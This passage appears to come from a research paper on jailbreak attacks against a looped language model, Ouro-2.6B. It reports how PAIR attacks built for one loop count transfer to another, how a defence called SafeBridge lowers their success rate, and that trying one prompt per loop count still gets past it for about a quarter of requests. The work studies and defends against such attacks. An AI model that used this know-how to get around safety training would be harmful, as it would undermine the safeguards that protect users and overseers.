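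Changing the number of loops doesn't reliably defeat an existing attack either. On Ouro-2.6B after DPO, attacks built for two loops succeeded 66.2% of the time when the model ran three, slightly more often than attacks built for three. SafeBridge reduced that 66.2% to 12.0%. But when an attacker could try four PAIR prompts per request, one built for each number of loops, at least one worked on the SafeBridge version for 24.3% of requests.
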